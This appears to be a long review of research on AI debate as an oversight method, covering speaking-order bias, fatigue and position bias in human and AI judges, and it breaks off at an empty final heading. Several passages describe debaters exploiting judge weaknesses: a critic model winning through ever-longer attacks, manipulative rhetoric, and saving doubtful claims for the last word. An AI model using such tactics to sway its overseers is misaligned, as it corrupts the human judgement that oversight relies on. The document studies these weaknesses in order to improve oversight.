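# Order effects and judge fatigue when people oversee competing AI advisors

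## How a person judges between rival AI arguments, and where order and fatigue enter

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which is right. The judge has to read one argument before the other, and a judge with many cases will reach some of them fresh and others after hours of reading. Both the order and the fatigue might change the verdict, though neither affects which answer is true.

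A person who knows little about aviation might have to judge what US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft was in the 1970s. One AI system argues that the government restricted an existing market, and another argues that policy was still at the stage of exploratory research. The first answer is correct, but a judge who already believed that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably find the second more natural. This example is one of 100 such pairs of claims that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, on scientific and technological topics that most people have barely heard of.

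Laypeople may have to judge between AI arguments even though experts exist, because AI systems may come to know more than anyone available to check them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points to questions that need several kinds of expertise at once, such as whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, and to questions that may one day need deeper expertise than any human has. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor cannot check directly. Debate is one proposed answer, in the hope that a judge who could never have found the flaw in a false argument can recognise it once an opponent points it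 out.

Someone may act on the verdict directly, and then a wrong verdict spoils that one decision. Developers may also use the verdict as a training reward, which strengthens whatever behaviour won, so the debaters learn partly from the judge's habits. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters this way at Google DeepMind with an AI model as the judge. One debater solved a mathematics problem, the other attacked the solution, and the judge model voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

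### What happens in a debate

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judge picks one of the two claims and states a confidence from 0 to 100 before the debate begins. Each debater writes an opening argument of at most 100 words, then a second and a third that answer what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The two write each round simultaneously, though other designs let the second speaker see the first speaker's text before replying. The judge reads the whole exchange, chooses again and gives a new confidence.

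Other experiments give the judge more to do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used three rounds, in which debater A wrote first, then debater B, then the judge. The judge could use each turn to question either side or ask for clarification.

Irving and Askell give an example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which a single turn changes the outcome. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If the debate ended there, Alaska would win. But the second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, the first has no answer, and Bali wins.

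Researchers test whether an opposing AI helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where a rater sees one system's answer and no rebuttal. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Akbir Khan and others in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were therefore wrong more often.

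### Whether debate helps human judges

Irving and Askell argued early on for testing debate with people. Training rewards a debater only for winning, they argued, so the method depends on honest arguments winning with real human judges, and only experiments could show whether they do. AI systems in 2019 could not debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters in the meantime. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert never noticed, and the judge sided with the dishonest debater.

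Recent results with AI debaters are modestly better than that. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments. In the experiment that tested debate most directly, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, the share barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate figure comes from far fewer than 507 people (the percentages imply about 92). They started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, are therefore probably a fairer guide to the benefit than the 16-point rise. The other three groups also read debates, and their scores rose by roughly 4 to 11 points, but none of those increases was statistically significant.

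Rahman and colleagues found a smaller gain, using more data. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Both groups gained about seven points from debate, which matters because a method that helped only people who already leaned towards the correct answer would be of little use for oversight.

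Simply believing the AI is a tougher baseline for debate than consultancy. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which people who discussed a hard question with a language model got 69% right. People who also read a one-turn argument for each answer got 73%, and the model alone got 75%. With only one turn per side, the result is weak evidence about longer debates, but it does show that beating consultancy is a weak test.

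Debate seems to help, but judges still get between three and four verdicts in ten wrong. Some of those errors must come from the difficulty of the questions and from what judges believed beforehand. The order in which judges see arguments and cases may also cause some.

### Order within a case, and place in the queue

Within a single case, order means which side the judge reads first. *Primacy* means that what the judge reads first has more influence, as when the judge reads that the government restricted an existing market, settles on that view, and treats everything the other side writes as quibbling. *Recency* means that what the judge reads last has more influence, as when the judge finishes the transcript with the exploratory-research argument fresh in mind and votes for it.

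Primacy and recency are hard to separate in a debate with a fixed speaking order, because the side that opens also gives up the last word. Primacy helps that side and recency hurts it, so an experiment that records only who won measures the difference between the two effects. That difference can be large. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

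The previous case can also affect how a judge sees the current one. A *contrast effect* makes a case look worse after a strong one or better after a weak one, as when an examiner gives an ordinary essay a lower grade after reading an outstanding one. It is less clear how this would work in a debate, because a brilliant exchange on the previous question could make both of the next debaters look dull without giving either an advantage. The judge might report less confidence but still pick the same winner. Contrast is a more natural worry where judges score one thing at a time.

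*Decision fatigue* is the tendency for decisions to get worse, or drift towards the default, after a person has made many of them. For example, a judge who weighs both sides carefully at nine in the morning might by the fortieth case just confirm whichever answer seemed likely at the outset. The term describes this pattern without specifying its cause. One proposed cause is *depletion*, the hypothesis that deciding uses up a limited mental resource. If that is right, a judge who has spent the morning on hard verdicts has less effort left for the next one, even if the judge is not bored, hungry or short of sleep.

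AISI's agenda raises a related problem for people who audit AI systems at work. Nearly everything they review will be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare case that is not. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and lists biased and context-sensitive judgement separately. It makes sense to separate fatigue from order effects here too, because swapping two arguments does not make a judge less tired, and a break does not change which argument came first.

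An experiment's design also limits which of these effects it can detect. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate so that one case could not affect the next, which means their study cannot measure queue effects. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged 8.8 debates each, at about 11 minutes per debate. That is more than an hour and a half per person, long enough that earlier cases could have affected later ones.

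### Bias and noise

A judge's errors can be noise or bias. *Noise* produces wrong verdicts without favouring a side, as when a distracted judge misreads a sentence that could have come from either advisor. *Bias* systematically favours one side, such as the one with the longer argument or the one that argued first. A noisy judge and a biased judge can be equally accurate, and if a verdict is used only to settle the case at hand, it may matter little which of them gives it.

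In training they are very different. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on errors in automatic reward checkers, sets out the arithmetic. Let $r^*$ be the reward a perfect judge would give, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the actual judge rewards a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ the chance that the judge refuses a correct one. If errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct, the average reward is

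$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

The first term is the same for everyone, so it drops out when training compares one attempt with another, leaving the true signal multiplied by a number smaller than 1.

In a debate with one right and one wrong side, every mistaken verdict both rewards a wrong answer and rejects a correct one. The rates of these two errors therefore both equal the judge's overall error rate $e$, and the honest side's average advantage is $1-2e$. A judge who is right 70% of the time, as Rahman and colleagues' judges were, gives the honest side an advantage of 0.4. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time gives it only about 0.15. As long as the errors are noise, though, even this smaller advantage favours the truth, and collecting more verdicts will make it clear.

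That stops working when errors depend on something the debater controls. If false arguments win more often when they are long, training will push debaters to write longer arguments, and the judge's error rate will rise as they learn to do so. *Checking the Checkers* makes the same distinction between systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger, and random errors, which it cannot.

Kenton and colleagues set no length limit in their early runs. The critic's attacks grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the AI judge favored long answers. Word limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic no room to explain its objections. A human judge may have different weaknesses, but a critic would have the same incentive to find them.

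Geoffrey Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that repeating a question corrects for random errors in human judgment, but the only way to avoid a systematic error is to ask a different question. Because debaters influence which questions reach the judge, he worries that trained debaters might steer most debates towards questions people get wrong, even if those are only a tiny fraction of the questions people normally meet.

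Noise still slows learning, and a judge whose accuracy is near 50% teaches almost nothing. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which deals with mistakes in the answer keys used for training, warns that errors in practice are often systematic and not purely random.

Order bias is unusual in this respect because debaters normally don't choose when they speak. If a coin toss decides, a preference for the first speaker helps the true side as often as the false one, and over many debates it behaves much like noise, though the noise can be large. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, if each order were equally common, judges would be right about 52% of the time and the advantage from honesty would be 0.04. Debaters could still learn to exploit whichever position they are given. An opening speaker could frame the question in terms that suit its answer,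 and a closing speaker could save a doubtful claim for the final turn, when nobody can reply.

Fatigue could add noise to judges' decisions if they guess when tired, or bias if they fall back on the most familiar answer. Debaters could exploit that bias even without knowing when a judge was tired, because training would reward whatever worked on average across all judges, including tired ones.

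## Human judges of AI debates: does the first speaker win?

Human judges of short written debates probably lean towards the side they read first, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. It comes mainly from an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which judges were right much more often when the true side spoke first. But the experiment used only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first.

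### Four mysteries and 68 debates

Liu and colleagues built their debates from short detective stories with known solutions. They avoided serious crimes, so the cases involve a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. This choice kept the false answer reasonably plausible.

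The judges never saw the original story and knew the case only from the debate, which had three stages with one speech per side in each. The debaters first retold the events, each selecting facts that suited its own case without accusing anyone. They then made their accusations and finally wrote rebuttals. Side A spoke first at every stage, so Side B also gave the final speech of the debate.

In the necklace story, a hostess leaves her necklace on the bed during a dinner party, and a guest named Fiona Duncan steals it. The other suspect is a clumsy colonel, who is innocent. Fiona's accuser cited her pointed heels, which leave dents in the thick carpet. The colonel's accuser cited his large coat pockets and his trip to a restroom from which the necklace was visible. Fiona's accuser went first in all 17 versions of the story, so nobody in the experiment read the case against the colonel first.

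One of the 17 versions was plain. In each of the other 16, one side used one of four styles meant to exploit a weakness in judges: repeatedly returning to one opening fact, adding length, committing logical fallacies or describing ordinary facts in professional jargon. Each style appeared twice on each side. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the side using the style and none away from that side.

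Each of the 369 judges read one debate. They had to open the six speeches in order and wait for a countdown before opening the next. The countdowns assumed a reading speed of 600 words per minute and totaled 61 to 83 seconds, which implies debates of roughly 600 to 830 words. Judges could return to earlier speeches before deciding, and they earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers collected 400 responses but dropped 29 from people who read implausibly fast and 2 from people who could not say what had happened in the story.

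### The results by speaking order

Of the 179 judges who read the true side first, 63% named the culprit, compared with 41% of the 190 who read it second. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 32 percentage points. Among the 72 judges who read a plain debate, the gap was twice as large: 75% named the culprit when the true side came first and 32% when it came second. If the 32% is right, asking more people to read the debate in that order would make a majority verdict less likely to be correct.

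Across both speaking orders, 190 of the 369 judges (51.5%) were right, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. That is a poor result for debate in general, although the task was unusual because the judges could not bring outside knowledge to the case.

The 75% and 32% figures deserve less weight than the gap between them suggests. The 75% comes from 32 people who each read one of two transcripts, and the 32% from 40 people who each read one of two others, so a quirk in a single transcript could change either figure a lot. The 297 judges of manipulated debates were right about 60% of the time when the true side spoke first and 43% when it spoke second, a gap of 17 points, compared with 43 points in the plain debates.

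Judges also chose the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%). This gap mostly reflects their general preference for the first speaker, and is not separate evidence that rhetoric works better from the opening position. Judges of manipulated debates chose the first speaker 58% of the time overall. A general preference of that size would raise the manipulated side's share by about 8 points when it spoke first and lower it by about 8 points when it spoke second, which accounts for the whole gap. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap in much the same way.

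Some features of the design probably helped whoever spoke first. The opening speech introduced the judge to the entire case, so the second speaker had to retell events that the judge had already pictured. The closing speaker had few of the usual advantages of going last. The rules barred new evidence from the rebuttals, and the AI debaters wrote them in reply to a planned summary of the opposing claim, not to the opponent's actual words. A closing speaker who could save new evidence for the end or attack a careless sentence might do better. In mock trials, for instance, later evidence often counts for more.

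### Speaking first compared with rhetoric

The study's main finding was that manipulative rhetoric shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used it. The gap between speaking orders was 21.5 points, so speaking first appears two and a half times as powerful as the rhetoric the experiment was designed to test.

The two numbers are on different scales, though, because the figure for order is a full difference and the figure for rhetoric is half of one. Side A won 66.9% of the time when it had the manipulative style and 49.7% when Side B had it, a difference of 17.2 points. Liu and colleagues report half of that, as the average shift towards the manipulated side. On a common scale, moving the true side from second to first was associated with a change of 21.5 points, only slightly more than the 17.2-point change caused by moving the rhetoric from one side to the other.

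Liu and colleagues also looked for judges who were harder to mislead, but had little success. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Judges who had judged or taken part in debates before were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and people who knew detective stories well did worse than people who did not (42% against 58%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance). Judges who said they were familiar with the rhetorical trick used in their debate followed it as often as other judges did.

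Confidence was a more useful guide to accuracy in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, where accuracy rose from 61.3% among all judges in the pooled sample to 75.0% among those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100. One possible reason is that judges sometimes have relevant knowledge when assessing real scientific claims, but never when assessing an invented burglary. Neither result directly concerns speaking order. Liu and colleagues compared confidence and expertise with accuracy and susceptibility to rhetoric, but did not report testing whether confident or experienced judges leaned less towards the first speaker.

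### Order and story changed together

Liu and colleagues' study confounds speaking order with differences between stories. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and no story appeared in both orders, so comparing judges who read the true side first with those who read it second also means comparing different stories. Liu and colleagues argue that balancing the order lets them estimate its effect without confounding, but the balance only ensures that order did not favour the truth overall. The rhetoric result avoids this problem because every story has versions with the manipulative style on each side.

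The table combines several results from the paper's appendices. The columns for human judges cover only the 242 people who explained their verdicts. The gap between orders was wider in this group (69% versus 40%) than in the full sample, so the table somewhat overstates the gap. The website column shows how readers of the full story divided their "guilty" votes between the culprit and the rival. The last column shows how many of the six AI models picked the culprit in the plain debate.

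| Story | True side spoke | Human judges correct | Human judges choosing first speaker | Website votes for culprit | AI models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 49% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 71% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

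Suppose that a share $a_s$ of judges would name the culprit in story $s$ if order made no difference, and that the true side gains $t$ points by speaking first instead of second. Expected accuracy is then $a_s + t/2$ in a story where the true side opens and $a_s - t/2$ in a story where it does not. Averaging over each pair of stories and subtracting gives

$$\text{gap between orders} = t + (\bar a_{\text{first}} - \bar a_{\text{second}}).$$

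The experiment measures the left-hand side, which is about 21.5 points. If the two pairs of stories were equally easy, all of that is the effect of order. If the quarterback and necklace stories were 21.5 points easier, order had no effect. If they were harder, the true effect is larger than 21.5 points. The released responses are not enough to tell which of these is right, because nobody read any of the four stories in the opposite order, and recruiting more judges for the same 68 debates would not help.

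Accuracy on the trophy and briefcase stories differed by 22 points, even though both had the same speaking order. That is about as large as the gap Liu and colleagues attribute to order, so differences in difficulty of this size are quite plausible.

The reported significance level (p < .001) is misleading for the same reason. It was calculated as if the 369 judges were 369 separate tests of speaking order, but order varied only between four stories. Suppose order made no difference and someone chose at random which two stories would have the true side first. There are six ways to choose two stories out of four, so the two easiest would end up in that group one time in six, rather than the less than one time in a thousand that the reported level implies.

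Order was also not among the hypotheses that Liu and colleagues preregistered (recorded before collecting data). They balanced order as a precaution and analysed it afterwards, along with confidence, expertise, the detection of bias and the judges' written reasons. Analysing so many things makes a chance finding more likely, but having only four stories is a bigger problem.

### Were two of the stories simply easier?

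The website votes roughly measure how hard each mystery is without a debate, and they suggest that speaking order had a real effect. The culprit received an average of 68% of the votes in the two stories where the true side spoke first in the later debates, and 72% in the other two. The first pair was slightly harder by this measure, yet debate judges did much better on it than on the second pair.

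The necklace and trophy stories show this most clearly. Website readers were almost evenly split between Fiona and the colonel, but two thirds of the debate judges correctly chose Fiona, whose accuser spoke first. Readers had little trouble identifying the wrestler's manager as the trophy thief, but debate judges, who read the case against the innocent wrestler first, were evenly split. Both differences are in the direction a first-speaker advantage would produce.

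The AI models' verdicts on the plain debates look similar. The models read the same transcripts in the same order as the human judges, and were right 5 times out of 12 when the true side spoke first and 8 times out of 12 when it spoke second. So the transcripts with the true side first do not seem to have made the culprit more obvious. This is weaker evidence than the website votes, partly because there are only 24 verdicts and some AI judges have order biases. A model that favours the second speaker would produce the same numbers.

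The judges' written explanations, however, suggest that the quarterback and necklace stories, which had the true side first, may have been easier to judge as debates, even though they were no easier to solve as stories. Of the 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 53 had read one of these two stories. Judges who relied on such evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were correct, compared with 4 of the other 16. The briefcase story offers nothing as concrete. Its readers have to work out which of four railway porters is a famous thief in disguise, mostly from their ages and manners. This explanation assumes that a debate conveys a physical clue better than an impression of someone's character.

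Physical evidence can't explain everything, because in the quarterback story the judges who cited it were right less often than the others (63% versus 76%). The verdicts also partly shape the explanations, since a judge who has decided on Fiona will naturally mention her heels, whatever led to that decision.

A first-speaker advantage in these debates seems more likely than not. The first speaker won clearly in three of the four stories and roughly tied in the fourth, and nothing in the website votes suggests that the culprits in the first pair were easier to identify. The size of the advantage is much less certain and could be anywhere from a few points to more than the 21.5 the paper reports.

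### The same debate in both orders

A better experiment would show the same debate in both orders to different judges. Half the judges of the necklace story would read Fiona's accuser first, and the other half would read the colonel's accuser first, with the wording unchanged. In the equation above, $a_s$ would then be the same on both sides of the comparison and cancel, leaving only $t$.

The speeches have to make sense in either order, which rules out debates where the second speaker answers the first within the same round. Liu and colleagues' debates would need little or no rewriting, because the debaters wrote their accusations independently and each rebuttal answers a claim the other side made in an earlier stage.

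This would not take an enormous number of people. When accuracy is close to 50%, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level if the number of judges in each order is about

$$n \approx \frac{3.9}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a gap of 21.5 points ($\delta = 0.215$) takes about 85 judges per order, or 170 altogether, so Liu and colleagues' 369 would have been more than enough. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390 per order. It would also be worth using many more than four debates, since a preference for the first speaker in a debate about a burglary may not carry over to one about medicine or computer code.

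Swapping the two sides completely would not separate primacy from recency, because it changes both who opens and who closes. Two further versions would separate them. Reversing only the final pair of speeches changes who closes but not who opens, so any change in the verdicts reflects the effect of speaking last. Reversing only the first pair isolates the effect of speaking first.

### Other AI debates with human judges

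Carro and colleagues already have debates suited to testing whether human judges favour the first speaker. They produced each of their 100 debates in both argument orders, giving 200 transcripts, to guard against position bias. They report accuracy by order for their AI judges, several of which strongly favoured the first argument, but not for their human judges.

A reanalysis of their data might still answer the question. Across three of their experiments, 324 people read a debate and then individually judged the claim it discussed. If about half of them read each order, a reanalysis could detect a gap of around 16 points. It would miss a smaller bias, but it should show whether the gap in Liu and colleagues' study also appears with scientific questions and a simultaneous format. Using the judges' opinions from before the debate, researchers could also check whether the first argument mainly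 sways those who were unsure.

Rahman and colleagues had more verdicts, from 448 debates, but their headline accuracy combines all the sessions regardless of which side opened. Estimating the effect of order from these data would require knowing whether, for the same claim, the true side was sometimes debater A, who always wrote first, and sometimes debater B. If the true side was always the same debater for a given claim, the problem with the four mysteries would return, though averaging over up to 121 claims would make it far less serious.

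Letting judges question the debaters, as Rahman and colleagues did, might also weaken any effect of order. Liu and colleagues' judges could only read, so an early impression went unchallenged unless the other side addressed it. A judge who can ask the second speaker about a doubtful point can test that impression. But a judge who already favours debater A may put the hard questions to debater B.

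### Speaking order in competitive debating

Human debate tournaments should be a good place to look for speaking-order effects because they produce many decided debates. Liu and colleagues took their three-stage structure and some of their quality checks from competitive debate formats, but they cite no figures on how often the first speaker wins in those formats, so their paper includes no outside data to check its result against.

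Raw win rates from tournaments would be hard to interpret. In Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-against-one format common in American schools, the side that supports the motion speaks both first and last. If that side won more often, the cause could be the opening, the closing or the choice of motions. Public Forum, a format for teams of two, is more promising because either side may open. But the team that wins a coin toss chooses either its side of the motion or its speaking position, and presumably picks whatever it thinks gives it the better chance. An organiser who wanted to isolate the effect of speaking order would have to assign both sides and speaking positions at random.

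## AI judges of AI debates: swapped arguments and the last word

Unlike people, an AI judge can read the same debate twice, once in each order, without remembering the first reading. A researcher can therefore see whether its verdict on each debate changed. This avoids the main weakness of the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which no story appeared in both orders.

The results apply only to the particular AI models tested, so a model's strong preference for the first argument is almost no evidence about whether people share it. AI judges still matter for oversight because developers also train debaters on AI verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did.

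### Who can reply to whom

Suppose debaters A and B argue for three rounds in a sequential debate, and A goes first. B reads A's opening argument before writing its own, A then answers B's opening, and so on. B can answer all three of A's arguments, but A can answer only B's first two because the debate ends with B's third.

In a simultaneous debate, A and B write their openings without seeing each other's. Each reads the other's opening before writing a second argument, and the other's second argument before writing a third. Each can answer the other's first two arguments, but neither can answer the other's third. The judge still has to read one of the two texts first in every round.

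Speaking second in a sequential debate may therefore help in two ways. The second speaker gets an extra chance to rebut, and it may also benefit from being read last. In a simultaneous debate, only this effect of position remains, and researchers can measure it by swapping the two texts within each round. The same swap would make a sequential debate incoherent.

If the debaters are evenly matched and argue each side equally often, the two advantages add up in a simple way. Let $W$ be the second speaker's win rate in sequential debates, and $L$ the win rate of whoever the judge reads last in simultaneous ones. Then

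$$W - 0.5 = (W - L) + (L - 0.5).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the extra rebuttal, and the second is the effect of being read last. If $L$ is 0.45 and $W$ is 0.60, the rebuttal adds 15 percentage points and being read last subtracts 5. So a judge can lean towards the argument it reads first and still pick the second speaker in most sequential debates.

### The second speaker's advantage in sequential debates

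*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates. The debates covered subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Because these questions have no agreed answer, the study could measure which debater won but not whether the judge was right.

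The study began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which none of the four debating models changed its view when the wording changed. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debater wrote three arguments of about 200 words per debate, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

Each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for 290 debates per pair. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would rarely win more than about 162 (56%) by chance. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also the most lopsided pairing, with o3 winning 76% of the debates, so order had less room to matter.

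However, the opening speaker also always chose which side to argue, and the second speaker had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, which Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the opener's own beliefs. In one case, a model that put duty above retribution read that the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their own view to suit the judge described to them, but the description was false. The real judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective.

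This may have given the second speaker the easier side to argue. In Carro and colleagues' ratings of simultaneous debates, where every model argued both sides, all four models were less persuasive when arguing against their own beliefs. The judge may also have agreed with the view the opener had abandoned, since AI models tend to give similar answers to ordinary moral questions. On a typical question, the judge picked the same side in 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on simultaneous debates, even though these covered both reading orders and had each model argue each side.

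A judge that settled in its views could produce a large second-speaker advantage without caring about order at all. Suppose the judge picks its usual side 84.5% of the time in either order, and openers choose the other side in a share $q$ of debates. The second speaker then wins

$$0.845\,q + 0.155\,(1-q) = 0.155 + 0.69\,q$$

of the time. If openers choose the judge's less favoured side in 59% of debates, the second speaker wins 56%, which is already enough to look statistically significant. If they choose it in 80% of debates, the second speaker wins 71%.

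Carro and colleagues let each model open once, which they argue rules out effects of this kind. This stops a stronger model from always having the better position, but it balances the sides only when the two models choose different sides. If both choose the same side when they open, that side goes first both times.

The released debates could help settle this. If the second speaker still wins more often than usual when the first speaker has the side the judge normally prefers, then speaking second does help. Until someone checks, the result is only weak evidence that having the last word is an advantage.

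Earlier studies disagree about that advantage. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side concluded the debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debate, and concluded that the extra rebuttal was unimportant. But a comparison of overall accuracy can easily miss an order effect, because the effect largely cancels out if the true side speaks second half the time.

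### Swapping the arguments in simultaneous debates

The clearest evidence about position comes from 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which AI judges read simultaneous debates on scientific and technological facts with the arguments in both orders. Three of the judges, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, were small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The fourth was the larger Claude Sonnet 4.

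Most of the judges in these experiments received a background belief in their instructions. In the debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, some judges started from the correct belief that such aircraft exist and others from the false belief that they don't. The table shows the share of correct verdicts among judges with the correct background belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | Correct argument first | Correct argument second |
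|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 90.9% | 96.0% |

Gemma was right 94.8% of the time when it read the correct argument first and 29.3% of the time when it read the same argument second. Since the debates were the same, the winner must have changed with the order in at least 65% of them. Overall, Gemma chose the first argument about 83% of the time, so its $L$ in the earlier equation is about 0.17. An extra rebuttal would have to raise the second speaker's chance of winning by about 33 percentage points to make it even.

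The background beliefs did not cause this order effect. Without a background belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time, respectively. Judges with a false background belief also did better when the correct argument came first, though most of their verdicts were still wrong.

Averaging over the two orders can make debate look harmful when the order causes most of the harm. Gemma's average accuracy fell from 77% before the debate to 62% after it, but that average combines debates that greatly improved the judge's accuracy with debates that greatly reduced it. The same happened on a smaller scale with Llama and Qwen.

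A developer could not have spotted these errors from Gemma's self-reported confidence, which averaged above 93 out of 100 in every condition, including some in which the model was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

It is less certain that Gemma was responding to the order of the arguments themselves. The judge's instructions list the two claims as Statement 1 and Statement 2 before the transcript begins. If the claims swapped places in that list whenever the arguments did, a model that favours Statement 1 would produce the same figures. This is plausible because GPT-3.5's verdicts in the 2024 analysis also depended on the labels for the two sides. Swapping the arguments while keeping the list fixed would distinguish the two explanations. Either bias would give one debater an unfair advantage.

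Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate when the correct argument came second, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because more capable models read more carefully, or because Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the answers. Without a background belief, it was right about 85% of the time before reading any debate, and the order of arguments is unlikely to sway a judge that already knows the answer. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because people want debate for questions that the judge cannot answer alone.

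### The direction of the bias varies between tasks

Tests outside debate suggest that newer models can still be strongly affected by order. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the pairs where a model's preference changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 but smaller, had 908 such pairs. In 794 of them it chose the second summary both times, and in one it chose the first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position.

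The same model can favor the second position on one task and the first on another. In the *BayesJudge* tests, GPT-4o-mini changed its preference on 329 pairs of summaries, and it chose whichever came second in 273 of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the same model on pairs of answers to 29 questions and found that it mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of them. The second sample is small, but the contrast makes it risky to measure a model's bias on one task and use the result to correct its judgments on another.

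*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had already reported position bias among AI debate judges. The 2026 figures show how large the effect can be when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

### When the debaters decide the answer themselves

"Debate" can also mean that several AI models discuss a question and then vote on the answer, with no separate judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found a strong advantage for the first speaker in this kind of debate. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority answer in the final round became the group's answer. The experiment covered ten combinations of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions.

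Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the stronger and weaker models had given different answers on their own and the group settled on one of them. Groups chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less. Groups got 68.8% of the questions right when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

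These figures measure how speakers influence one another, not how a judge weighs two finished arguments. Only the first speaker answers without seeing another answer. When the stronger model speaks last, it follows two weaker models that may already agree, and it may give in to them. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this. The stronger model's influence when it spoke last rose by 9.6 points if it was told to be less agreeable and fell by 11.1 points if it was told to be more agreeable. A judge who hears one argument from each side faces no such majority.

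The advantage may also depend on how long the discussion lasts and what it is about. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders among a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral AI agent. In the early rounds, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican opened and leaned left when the Democrat opened. Most of the difference had disappeared by the closing remarks.

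Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and others that found the opposite order effect. The agents had written their views independently, and the researchers changed only the order in which other agents read them. The views placed later had more influence. So even in group discussions, going first can help an agent when its words shape what the others write, but being read last can help when all the views are already written.

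### How much depends on the format

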